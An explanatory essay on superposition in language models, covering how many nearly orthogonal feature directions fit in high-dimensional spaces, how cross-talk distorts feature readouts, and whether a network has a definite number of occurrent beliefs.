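# Near-orthogonal features, interference and whether a neural network has a determinate number of beliefs

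## The question and the terms it needs

Neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, appear to represent many more properties of a text than they have numbers to hold them in. Each property has its own direction in a space of many dimensions, and the directions overlap slightly, so a measurement of one property also picks up a little of others. This is mainly a practical problem for researchers who want to find out what a model is doing. It also bears on whether a network has a definite number of beliefs active at a given moment, which is a question in the philosophy of mind.

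### Features as directions

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at each layer the state of the computation is a list of numbers called the activation vector. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes this list as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron in the layer, where a neuron is a unit that holds one number. In large models the number of dimensions, m, is typically in the thousands.

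The individual numbers seldom correspond to anything a person could name. Researchers have had more success interpreting directions in the space. A feature is a property that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", and its feature direction is an arrow of length one (a unit vector) that stands for that property. The best-known example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. As Beckmann and Queloz recount, activity along this direction rose when text in any language mentioned the bridge or a picture showed it, and it reached its highest values only for that bridge. The researchers then forced the activity to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. So the model's later computation uses this direction, which makes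 it more than a convenient correlate for people who study the model.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that features combine by addition. An early sign of it came from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put the general claim in the form that most later work has adopted:

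a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃ + … (one term for each of the N features)

Here a is the activation vector, each d is a feature direction, and each c is a coefficient, the amount of that direction in the sum. Most coefficients are zero on any one input. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, illustrate this with the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", which concerns tennis, two named players, a championship match, England and a decisive win, but almost nothing else a model can represent. Their version of the hypothesis sets an upper limit on the number of features active at once. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) adds a constant vector to the sum and treats a feature as active when its coefficient differs from zero. On that definition, the number of active features is definite because it equals the number of nonzero coefficients.

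A toy case shows where the trouble comes from. Suppose a layer has only two dimensions but three features:

- "in French", with direction (1, 0)
- "about tennis", with direction (0, 1)
- "sarcastic", with direction (0.6, 0.8)

An earnest French article about tennis might have coefficients of 2 for French, 1 for tennis and 0 for sarcasm. The activation vector is then 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) + 0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2, 1). To read a feature off this vector, one projects the vector onto the feature's direction, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The readout value is 2 for French and 1 for tennis, both correct. For sarcasm it is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, the same as for French, although sarcasm's coefficient is 0.

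That entire reading is interference, the part of a readout value that comes from other active features. Its size depends on the overlap between directions, which is measured by projecting one onto another. The overlap is zero for directions at right angles, and here it is 0.6 between sarcasm and French and 0.8 between sarcasm and tennis. Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to one another, so some overlap is unavoidable, and with only two dimensions it is large. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold far more directions than it has dimensions, with only slight overlaps between them. Elhage and colleagues call storing more features than dimensions "superposition", and write that, as a side effect, "one feature activating looks like other features slightly activating".

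Researchers still dispute how far the linear picture holds for real models. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) found 447 new papers using the phrase in 2025, against two in 2022, and complain that few of them treat the hypothesis as something evidence could refute. They separate a strong version, on which every feature a network uses has a direction, from a weak version, on which some do. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as the circle in which language models arrange the days of the week. The weak version has a great deal of evidence behind it, but the choice of feature matters. In a small model trained on the board game Othello, simple linear readers distinguished black pieces from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. The weak version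 is enough to raise the question of number, since the puzzle arises wherever features have overlapping directions, though a count of directions would miss anything a network represents in some other way.

For a property that comes in degrees, such as loudness, Beckmann and Queloz allow that a larger coefficient may correspond to more of the property. A text either mentions the Golden Gate Bridge or it doesn't, but the coefficient still comes in degrees. In such cases, they take it to reflect how salient the input makes the bridge, or how much evidence the input gives for it, for the purpose of predicting the next token.

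### Vehicles, contents and occurrent beliefs

The word "feature" causes confusion here because researchers sometimes apply it to a property of the input and sometimes to a component inside the model, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Philosophers call the first the content and the second the vehicle. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an introduction to the distinction for AI researchers, illustrates it with a map, where the lines on the paper are the vehicle and the territory is the content. The definition above uses "feature" for the content, so the vehicle is the activity along the feature's direction.

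A tokening is the occurrence of a vehicle of a given type at a particular time. (This sense of "token" is unrelated to the pieces of text also called tokens.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of a spreadsheet. When someone types a 4 into a cell, the computer tokens a sentence in its machine language that amounts to "numerical value 4 in cell A1". A feature direction depends on what the network learned in training, so it is there all the time, but a tokening along that direction can occur only when the network processes something.

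On the usual account of vehicles, two physical states count as the same vehicle if they are alike in the respects to which the system's own processing is sensitive, according to *The realizers and vehicles of mental representation*, which follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea. This account sets no numerical threshold for how much activity a tokening takes. Whether a faint trace of sarcasm is a tokening depends on what the later layers do with it, so nobody can tell by looking at the trace alone. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, ask for the same kind of work in the dispute over whether large models are converging on one picture of reality. They want the states that carry content to be identified, and their role in the system shown, before anyone makes claims about what the model represents.

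A belief is the attitude of taking a proposition to be true, for example that Paris is the capital of France. Philosophers distinguish dispositional from occurrent belief. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous. He believes this dispositionally all year, but occurrently only when the thought occasionally comes to the front of his mind. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a version of the distinction for the view that beliefs are stored representations, on which a belief is occurrent while its content is activated.

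In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) applies the distinction to neural networks. He suggests that a network's weights, the numbers set during training and fixed across inputs, encode its dispositional attitudes, while its activations encode the occurrent ones. On this view, occurrent beliefs are encoded where features overlap. It doesn't follow that every active feature is a belief, since the concepts "kill" and "humans" may both be active whether the proposition is "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

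A feature's strength of activation is also different from a degree of confidence, which philosophers call credence and measure from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone with a credence of 0.75 that a restaurant is open should pay at most 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. A news story can strongly activate a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge while leaving it quite uncertain whether the bridge is open to traffic.

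Chalmers accepts that it is controversial whether language models have beliefs, because belief in the ordinary sense may require a mind. He therefore works with a looser category, generalized propositional attitudes, which plausibly includes even a thermostat's representation that the temperature is now 60 degrees. We can ask how many of these states a network has without first deciding whether it has a mind.

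### Why anyone would count

The main practical reason for asking the question comes from Chalmers's proposal for thought logging, in which a second system would take in the computational facts about an AI system and list its propositional attitudes as they come and go. His sample log, for a program playing chess, contains the goal of winning, a judgment with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. Chalmers wants such logs partly for safety, because people who oversee an AI system need to know its goals and its picture of the world, and they couldn't learn either from a list of active concepts. He expects the project to take decades.

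Chalmers also sees that a complete log may be impossible, because the list may be infinite. Anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q", for any q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more everyday example, in which a person who believes that there are eight planets seems also to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests that logging only occurrent attitudes, such as active judgments, could perhaps make the list finite. As alternatives, he mentions logging only the most significant attitudes on some scale, or searching for those that meet a given criterion.

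Restricting the log to occurrent attitudes solves the problem of the list's length, but a short list can still be indefinite. A small county may have only a few hills and still no exact number of them, because nothing fixes where one hill stops and the next begins. The even numbers, by contrast, go on forever, yet it is settled for any number whether it is one of them. The restricted log is definite only if it is likewise settled which occurrent attitudes belong on it.

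The philosopher Robert Rupert gave a more theoretical reason to count in 2011, when he argued that the number of active vehicles helps to explain behaviour. For example, he holds that the more face representations are active in a brain region that responds to faces, the more likely a person is to report seeing a face. If he is right, psychological explanations depend on there being such a number. But *The realizers and vehicles of mental representation* makes a good case that this example supports his claim less than he thinks. The experiments measured more or less neural activity, and did not show that the brain treats the extra activity as further, distinct vehicles. Similarly, more activity in a neural network need not mean more vehicles. Thought logging is a stronger reason to care about the number, because a log has to have entries.

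### The argument for indeterminacy

The case against a definite number of occurrent beliefs runs in five steps.

1. A network's features share a space with too few dimensions to keep them all at right angles, so their directions overlap.
2. Because the directions overlap, one active feature makes others appear slightly active.
3. Activation therefore comes in all degrees, and no level of it marks the point where a feature becomes present.
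4. An occurrent belief is the tokening of a content-bearing state, and in a network such a state consists of active features.
5. So there is no fact about how many of these states are present, and the number of occurrent beliefs is indeterminate.

The conclusion is about the network itself, not the limits of anyone's instruments. According to the argument, even someone who knew every weight and every activation would have no number of beliefs to report. In this respect, a network's beliefs are like hills, which have no definite number, and unlike the coins in a sealed jar, which have a definite number even if nobody ever opens it.

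The argument also takes the set of feature directions as given and concerns only how many of them are active. Which set is correct is a separate question. Peng and colleagues prove that only one efficient set exists under certain conditions, while Williams and colleagues doubt that a network must have a single true decomposition.

Once the directions are fixed, the argument is most open to objection where it moves from its second step to its third, from features that *appear* slightly active to features whose presence is a matter of degree. In the toy case, sarcasm had a readout value of 2 and a coefficient of 0. If coefficients determine which features are present, exactly two features were active, and the sarcasm readout was a measurement error. To derive indeterminacy from the overlap, a defender of the argument has to say either that the coefficients are not facts in their own right,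 or that they decrease gradually towards zero with no natural cutoff for counting features.

The toy case gives some support to the first of these replies. French at 1.25 and sarcasm at 1.25, with no tennis, also produce the vector (2, 1), and a mixture of all three features can too. So in two dimensions, the activation vector alone does not determine which features produced it, or even whether there were two or three. But the toy case has only two dimensions, and two active features out of three is not sparse. A trained model has thousands of dimensions and, if the hypothesis is right, only a small fraction of its features are active on any one token.

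## How many nearly orthogonal directions fit in a space

The toy case had two dimensions, whereas LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B, two open models from 2023, both have layers with m = 4,096. A space of that size can hold at least 28,000 directions if no overlap is larger than 0.1, and at least 6 × 10¹⁷ if the limit is 0.2, so the number that fits depends heavily on how much overlap one accepts.

If no overlap is allowed, so that all directions are at right angles to one another, a space of m dimensions holds at most m directions. If a weighted sum of such directions equals zero, projecting it onto any one of them removes every other term, so every weight must be zero. None of the directions can then be a combination of the others, and a space of m dimensions has room for at most m directions with that property. It is therefore a theorem that a network with more feature directions than dimensions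 must have some overlap, which is the first step of the argument for indeterminacy.

### Directions chosen at random

Let ε be the largest overlap one will accept, ignoring its sign. The easiest way to find many directions within this tolerance is to choose them by chance. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that this works for vectors whose m entries are each +1/√m or −1/√m, decided by tossing a fair coin. The squares of the entries add up to 1, so each vector has length one. To find the overlap of two such vectors, one multiplies the matching entries and adds the results. Each product is +1/m or −1/m with equal chance, so the overlap behaves like the number of heads minus the number of tails in m tosses, divided by m. In a long run of tosses, heads and tails nearly balance. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of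 this kind, limits the chance of a large imbalance:

chance that the overlap exceeds ε in size ≤ 2 · exp(−ε²m/2)

Here exp(x) means e to the power x. For m = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the chance is less than one in 390 million.

A typical overlap is much smaller than 0.1. Svozil (2025), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, derives its size for directions drawn evenly from the sphere. If the first direction is taken as an axis, the overlap is the second direction's coordinate along that axis. The squares of the second direction's m coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/m. The typical overlap is therefore about 1/√m, which is 1/64, or 0.0156, in 4,096 dimensions.

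This is hard to picture because spheres in three dimensions behave differently. On a globe of radius one, the band within 0.1 of the equator's plane covers a tenth of the surface. On a sphere of the same radius in 4,096 dimensions, that band covers all but about one part in seven billion of the surface. Whichever direction is the pole, almost every other direction lies near the equator and is therefore nearly perpendicular to the pole.

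The result for one pair leads to a result for a whole set. N directions form N(N−1)/2 pairs, and the chance that at least one pair overlaps too much is no greater than the sum of the chances for the separate pairs. (This is called the union bound.) The sum is less than N² · exp(−ε²m/2), which is at most 1 as long as N is no larger than exp(ε²m/4). Up to that size, a random draw has some chance of containing no bad pair, so a set without bad pairs must exist. The formula gives these numbers:

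| Largest overlap allowed | Range of angles | Directions guaranteed, m = 4,096 | Directions guaranteed, m = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 87° to 93° | 12 | 167 |
| 0.1 | 84° to 96° | 28,000 | 780 million |
| 0.15 | 81° to 99° | 10 billion | 10²⁰ |
| 0.2 | 78° to 102° | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10³⁵ |

The first row guarantees fewer directions than the space's 4,096 axes, which don't overlap at all, because the argument is crude. In 4,096 dimensions it improves on the axes only when the tolerance is above about 0.09. Sets built by computer can be much larger than the formula guarantees. *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (Luisto, 2025) compared several ways of generating them, including one that pushes directions apart as if they repelled each other. The best set of 8,000 directions in 2,048 dimensions had a largest overlap of 0.0525, a tolerance at which the formula guarantees only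 four directions. Nobody knows the true maximum in spaces with this many dimensions, because the question is a version of the sphere-packing problem, which is extremely hard in most dimensions.

If we pick a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, there is at least an 84% chance that every pair overlaps by less than 0.12. The largest overlap among the half a trillion pairs is usually about 0.11, about seven times the typical overlap.

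### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Writers on neural networks often derive these numbers from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984, as Levine (2026) does in *Math for AI Safety*. The lemma is about compressing data. Any N points, in a space of any dimension, can be mapped into m dimensions without changing any squared distance by more than a fraction δ, provided that m is at least some constant times log N / δ².

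To get nearly orthogonal directions from it, start with N perpendicular vectors of length one in a space of N dimensions, add the origin, and compress them all. The squared length of each vector is its squared distance from the origin, so it stays within δ of 1. The squared distance between two of the vectors was 2, and it stays within 2δ of 2. These distances fix the inner product of any two compressed vectors u and v:

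2(u · v) = |u|² + |v|² − |u − v|²

The right-hand side is at most (1 + δ) + (1 + δ) − (2 − 2δ) = 4δ, so the inner product is at most 2δ, and a similar calculation gives a lower bound. Rescaling the vectors to length one raises the upper bound slightly, to 2δ/(1−δ). Since m only has to grow with the logarithm of N, the number of directions can again grow exponentially with m. Svozil warns against multiplying this exponential by the one from the random construction, because both describe the same phenomenon. According to *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018), Kainen and Kůrková discovered in 1993 that such exponentially large sets exist.

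The lemma gives poor estimates of how many nearly orthogonal directions fit in a language model's space, because it has to preserve the distances in every possible set of points, which is more than the packing problem requires. Luisto applied it, with its usual constant, to 768 dimensions (the width of the smallest GPT-2 model) and a tolerance of about one third, and got a guarantee of 13 directions. The coin-toss argument guarantees more than a billion for the same dimensions and tolerance.

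### When the growth is exponential

The number of directions grows exponentially with the width only if the tolerance stays the same. At a tolerance of 0.1, doubling the width from 4,096 to 8,192 squares the guaranteed number, raising it from 28,000 to 780 million. If the tolerance also shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, from 0.1 to 0.071, then ε²m doesn't change and the guarantee stays at 28,000. A wider network could use its extra dimensions to hold more features at the same overlap or to reduce the overlap between its existing features, and the exponential growth applies only in the first case.

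A theorem of the mathematician Noga Alon shows that the slower growth is real and doesn't just reflect a weak guarantee. Put the overlaps of N directions into a square table, with a row and a column for each direction. The diagonal entries are 1, because each direction overlaps completely with itself, and all the other entries are at most ε in size. The rank of this table, meaning the number of its rows that are independent of one another, cannot exceed m, because all the directions lie in m dimensions. In the version that Garg and colleagues use, Alon's theorem states that the rank of such a table is at least a constant times

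log N / (ε² · log(1/ε))

when ε lies between 1/√N and 1/2. Together, the two facts mean that log N is at most a constant times m · ε² · log(1/ε).

For a fixed ε, this limit on log N is proportional to m, so N can grow exponentially in m but no faster. The random construction is close to the best possible, since its exponent is below the limit by a factor of log(1/ε), apart from constants. If ε instead shrinks like 1/√m, ε²m stays constant and log(1/ε) grows about half as fast as log m, so N can grow no faster than a fixed power of m.

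### The overlap that no arrangement avoids

Alon's theorem limits the number of directions at a given tolerance. An older result, the Welch bound of 1974, limits how small the overlaps can be for a given number of directions. Its proof uses the same table of overlaps, together with the table's eigenvalues, which are the factors by which it stretches space along its principal axes. At most m of them differ from zero. They add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which is N, and their squares add up to the sum of the squares of all the entries. When at most m numbers have a fixed total of N, the sum of their squares is smallest if they are all equal, and it is then m × (N/m)², or N²/m. The squares of all the entries therefore add up to at least N²/m. The diagonal entries account for N of this, which leaves

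total squared overlap ≥ N²/m − N = N(N−m)/m

with each pair counted twice.

For the French, tennis and sarcasm directions, N = 3 and m = 2, so the total must be at least 1.5. Their overlaps were 0, 0.6 and 0.8, which gives 2 × (0 + 0.36 + 0.64) = 2. Three directions at 120° to each other have overlaps of −0.5 and reach the minimum. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a set reaches the minimum when it covers all the dimensions evenly, whether or not all its pairs overlap equally.

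Dividing the total by the N(N−1) entries off the diagonal gives the smallest possible average. The largest overlap can't be below the average, which gives the Welch bound:

largest overlap ≥ √((N−m) / (m(N−1)))

For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, the Welch bound is 0.0156, which equals the typical overlap of random directions to three significant figures. The average squared overlap of random directions is less than half a percent above the minimum, so another arrangement can hardly lower it. It can only make the overlaps more equal, which brings the largest down from about 0.11 towards 0.0156. A set in which every overlap equals the Welch bound can have at most m(m+1)/2 members, about 8.4 million in 4,096 dimensions, and for many combinations of N and m no such set exists.

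The total overlap matters as well as the size of each overlap. In the example with a million directions, the squared overlaps of one direction with all the others add up to about 243 on average, compared with 1 for its overlap with itself. If every feature were active at once, the total interference could easily exceed the signal from the feature being read, even though no single overlap is large. Packing in this many directions is useful only because few features are active at a time.

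### Overlaps in trained models

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) measured overlaps in the output layers of language models. An output layer has one vector for each token in the model's vocabulary, and the model scores each candidate for the next token by projecting its final activation vector onto that token's vector. Vocabularies often contain more than 50,000 tokens, so these vectors have to overlap. Across four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with up to about 70 billion parameters, the average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the dimension of the space. Random directions and the best possible arrangement would both give this rate. The result fits with the vectors being spread widely through the space, but it can't show that training arranges them better than chance.

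The paper also reports an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for the models' loss, which measures their error in predicting the next token. Liu and colleagues argue that overlap causes much of this error. If so, the part of the loss that depends on width should be proportional to 1/m, an exponent of 1. The fitted value is close to 1, but 1 lies outside the stated margin. Depth usually increases with width, which makes the contribution of overlap hard to isolate. Shi and colleagues accept that the fits support a connection but consider its mechanism unproven.

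The small networks in the same paper are more informative about packing, because the researchers chose the features. They trained networks with 10 to 100 dimensions on artificial data with 1,000 features, using a training rule that encouraged superposition. The more common features ended up with overlaps close to the Welch bound. The number of these well-separated features grew as the square of the width m, at about m²/2, until it included all 1,000. The rarer features overlapped more. Training kept the overlaps near 1/√m, so the networks did not use the exponentially larger number of directions that looser tolerances allow.

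To apply this picture to language models, Liu and colleagues explicitly assume that each token counts as one feature. This is convenient because the number of tokens is known and each has its own vector. But features such as "in French" and "about tennis" are not tokens, and the vector for a word such as "Wimbledon" may well combine several features. Luisto interprets the vectors in a model's input layer as mixtures of feature directions. If that is right, the overlap between two words' vectors partly reflects what the words have in common, and is little evidence of how much the underlying features overlap.

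Luisto's own measurements also complicate the 1/m pattern. In the input layers of 13 models, the average overlap was always positive, usually well above the zero expected of random directions. It was 0.27 in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.31 in the next size up. With the spread Luisto reports, these averages imply average squared overlaps of about 0.076 and 0.098, while 1/m would be 0.0013 and 0.0010. GPT-2 uses the same vectors for its input and output layers, so these numbers are hard to reconcile with a decline in proportion to 1/m, at least within that family.

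A positive average means that the vectors all lean towards a common direction, but this need not make features hard to read. Garg and colleagues construct feature directions that are almost parallel, because they share one large component, and show that separate readout vectors can still recover each feature. This works because the vector used to read one feature is nearly perpendicular to the directions of the others. Here, the overlap between feature directions exaggerates the interference that a well-chosen readout would pick up.

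### Room and use

These numbers don't measure how many features a model has. The 6 × 10¹⁷ directions with overlaps below 0.2 exist in any space of 4,096 dimensions, including the activation space of an untrained network. Even if one can accurately read a property from a direction, such as whether a text is in French, that direction may only be correlated with what the network uses. Levine points out that showing that a network uses a direction requires an intervention, such as replacing the component along that direction with its value from another input and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment was an intervention of this general kind, but it established the use of only one direction.

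The numbers also concern pairs of directions, while an activation vector is a sum of several. Even when every pair is well separated, different combinations can add up to the same vector. The three directions at 120° are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be, but equal amounts of all three add up to zero, the same activation vector as when none of them is active.

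## What interference does to the reading of a feature

Two directions in a large space may overlap by only a hundredth or so, but projecting an activation vector onto a feature's direction adds up the overlaps with every active feature. Shi and colleagues split the resulting readout value into three terms. For a feature i with direction dᵢ and coefficient cᵢ:

readout value = cᵢ + (the sum, over every other feature j, of (dᵢ · dⱼ) × cⱼ) + dᵢ · e

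The coefficient cᵢ is the signal. It appears at full size because a direction of length one has an overlap of exactly 1 with itself.

Each of the other features contributes its coefficient multiplied by its overlap with dᵢ, and the sum of these contributions is the interference, or cross-talk. An inactive feature has a coefficient of zero, so it contributes nothing. Overlaps can be positive or negative, so the contributions partly cancel.

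The residual vector e is whatever the activation vector contains besides the listed features, such as noise or information that the network represents in some other way. Toy models usually set e to zero. Nobody has a complete list of a trained model's features, so e also includes any features missing from the list.

In the example of the French article about tennis, the sarcasm readout of 2 was all cross-talk, with a signal of 0. Cross-talk also distorts the readouts of active features. If the article were also sarcastic, with a coefficient of 1, the readout for French would rise from 2 to 2.6 while its coefficient stayed at 2.

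### Small coefficients and contaminated readouts

Calling a feature "partly active" can mean that its coefficient is small, so the activation vector contains a little of its direction, or that its readout is small but not zero. The second can happen even when the coefficient is zero, if other features supply the whole readout. Elhage and colleagues describe only a readout produced by interference when they write that one active feature "looks like" others slightly activating, whereas the argument for indeterminacy depends on the coefficient being small.

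In a small example from Levine, five feature directions in a plane point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72° apart. Neighbouring directions have an overlap of 0.31, and all other pairs have an overlap of −0.81. If features 1 and 2 are both active with a coefficient of 1, each has a readout of 1.31, because the other adds 0.31.

The result is worse if features 1 and 3 are active. Their overlap is negative, so each has a readout of only 0.19. Feature 2 lies between them and picks up 0.31 from each, so its readout is 0.62, the highest of all five, although its coefficient is zero. Directions 1 and 3 add up to about 0.62 times direction 2, so the activation vector is the same as if feature 2 were active alone with that coefficient. Whether feature 2 is active or its readout is only interference therefore can't be determined by measuring the activation vector. An experimenter who controls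 the input could find out by removing whatever activates features 1 and 3 and checking whether feature 2's readout disappears. Such exact coincidences are much easier to avoid in thousands of dimensions than in two.

A network's own output is also an unreliable guide to the coefficient. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a small network with 100 features, each active 2% of the time. The researchers switched on one feature at a time and compared the network's output with the value they had put in. Although the coefficient was at full strength, the output was too low, by almost the same amount for every feature. According to the researchers, the active feature leaks into the outputs of the many inactive ones, and the network limits the leak by shrinking all its outputs.

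Shrinking the readout can reduce the average error without making active features any easier to tell apart from inactive ones. Shi and colleagues compare the ordinary readout with the best possible linear one when the feature directions cover the space evenly and the coefficients are independent with equal variance. The best readout lowers the squared error by a factor of N/m, which is 244 for a million features in 4,096 dimensions. But it is just the ordinary readout divided by 244, so the signal and the cross-talk shrink together and their ratio stays the same.

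### A million features, a hundred of them active

An example where the right answer is known shows how much cross-talk can distort a count. Suppose a layer has m = 4,096 dimensions and N = 1,000,000 features with random directions. Exactly k = 100 features are active, each with a coefficient of 1, and the other 999,900 have a coefficient of 0. There is no residual, and which features are active is independent of their directions.

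An inactive feature's readout is the sum of its overlaps with the 100 active features. Each overlap is as likely to be negative as positive, and its typical size is 1/√m, or 0.0156. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the sum has a variance of k/m and a standard deviation of

√(k/m) = √(100/4,096) ≈ 0.156

This is only ten times the size of a single overlap because most of the positive and negative contributions cancel. The readout of an active feature is 1 plus cross-talk from the other 99, so it varies around 1 by almost the same amount. Sums of many small independent contributions approximately follow the bell-shaped Gaussian curve, which gives the share of features above any threshold:

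| Threshold | Active features above it | Inactive features above it | Total read as active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 27,400 | 27,500 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 690 | 790 |
| 0.6 | 99 | 62 | 161 |
| 0.7 | 97 | 4 | 101 |
| 0.8 | 90 | 0.2 | 90 |

The total varies so widely because inactive features outnumber active ones by about ten thousand to one. A threshold of 0.3 is 1.92 standard deviations above zero. Only 2.7% of inactive features exceed it by chance, but 2.7% of a million is about 27,000. A threshold of 0.7 is 4.48 standard deviations above zero, and only about four in a million inactive features exceed it, but some active features fall below it because their cross-talk is negative.

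The total of 101 at a threshold of 0.7 is nearly right only because two kinds of error almost cancel. The list omits about three active features and includes about four inactive ones. No threshold would give a correct list on a typical input, because the highest readout among the inactive features is usually about 0.75, while the lowest among the active ones is about 0.62.

If only 10 of the million features were active, the standard deviation would be 0.049, and the expected count would be almost exactly 10 at every threshold from 0.3 to 0.8. The directions and their overlaps would be the same as before. So the count is sensitive to the threshold only when the directions overlap and the number of active features is large relative to the width.

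In both versions of the example, every coefficient is 0 or 1 by stipulation, so the number of active features is definite and all the gradation in the readouts comes from cross-talk. The example therefore isn't evidence about whether coefficients in real networks are so clear-cut. But it does show that a count of readouts can range from 90 to 27,500 even when the number of active features is definite, so that range alone can't establish indeterminacy.

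Real coefficients presumably vary in size. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) gives a more general formula, in which the variance of the cross-talk is the number of active features, times their average squared coefficient, times the average squared overlap. If the 100 coefficients are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the standard deviation of the cross-talk rises to 0.18. About 15 of the active features are then "partly active" in the sense that their coefficients are below 0.3, while about 48,000 inactive features look partly active because cross-talk pushes their readouts above 0.3.

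A better arrangement of the directions would hardly help, since random ones are already close to the Welch bound. Even with the smallest average overlap the bound allows, the original total at a threshold of 0.5 would fall only from about 790 to about 770.

The Gaussian curve is a good approximation for random directions. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove that the readouts of inactive features follow the curve exactly when the length of the activation vector is held fixed and every entry of every direction is an independent Gaussian number. Directions drawn this way have lengths close to one, but not exactly one. In this example, the length of the activation vector varies by only about 1%. In *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, Vompa (2026) compared a similar approximation with simulations of up to 4,096 features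 in up to 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials for each combination of settings. The predicted and observed failure rates converged as failures became rare.

The assumption that features become active together regardless of their directions is much more doubtful. For any inactive feature in the example, some set of 100 others has overlaps with it that add up to about 6, far above the signal of an active feature. Such a set is almost never active by chance, but in a trained network neither the directions nor the combinations of active features are random.

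### Why training leaves interference in place

A network could avoid interference entirely by representing no more features than it has dimensions. To find out when training leads to superposition instead, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data in 2022. Their network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The input is a list of feature coefficients. The network multiplies each coefficient by that feature's direction, adds up the results to get an activation vector with fewer dimensions, and estimates each coefficient as follows:

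estimate = ReLU(readout value + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The bias b is a constant that the network learns for each feature. If b is −0.1, for example, the estimate is zero for every readout below 0.1. A negative bias removes small amounts of positive cross-talk but also lowers the estimates for active features. The trained networks made some directions longer to compensate.

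Training adjusts the directions and biases to minimise the loss, which is the average over many inputs of

I₁(c₁ − estimate₁)² + I₂(c₂ − estimate₂)² + … (one term for each feature)

Each I weights a feature by its importance. Each coefficient is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1.

Shi and colleagues work through the simplest case, with two features and one dimension. The features have opposite directions, +1 and −1, and each coefficient is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If only one feature is active, its readout is 1 and the other's is −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so both estimates are correct. If both are active, they cancel out and both readouts are 0, an error of 1 for each feature. This happens with probability p², so the expected total error is 2p². Storing one feature and always reading the other as absent has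 an expected error of p. When each feature is active 5% of the time, sharing the dimension gives an error of 0.005, compared with 0.05 for dropping a feature. Sharing has the lower expected error whenever p is below one half.

The benefit depends on ReLU. A linear readout cannot discard the −1, and even the best one leaves half of the variation in each feature unexplained, however rare the features are. Consistent with this, Elhage and colleagues found that networks without ReLU never represented more features than they had dimensions.

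With ReLU, the outcome depended on sparsity and importance. In a network with five features and two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that when features were usually active, the two most important took perpendicular directions and the other three got none. At 80% sparsity, the four most important features formed two opposite pairs. At 90%, all five had directions, which formed a pentagon. Sparsity reduces the loss from interference because features that are seldom active seldom interfere with one another. Importance determines how much the loss increases when a feature is left out.

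Elhage and colleagues also measured how much room each feature gets. For directions of length one,

dimensions per feature = 1 / (1 + the sum of its squared overlaps with all other features)

In an opposite pair, each feature has one overlap of −1, so it gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 of a dimension. In a triangle, each feature has two overlaps of −0.5, so it gets 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. In a pentagon, each feature's squared overlaps add up to 1.5, so it gets 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5. The three features in a triangle therefore use 3 × 2/3 = 2 dimensions, and the five in a pentagon use 5 × 2/5 = 2. When the researchers trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at these fractions and a few others. In the example with a million features, each gets about 1/244 of a dimension.

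These fractions describe how the network stores a feature, not how active the feature is on a particular input. A feature with two fifths of a dimension may have a coefficient of 1, 0 or anything in between, so the fraction does not mean that the feature is two-fifths present.

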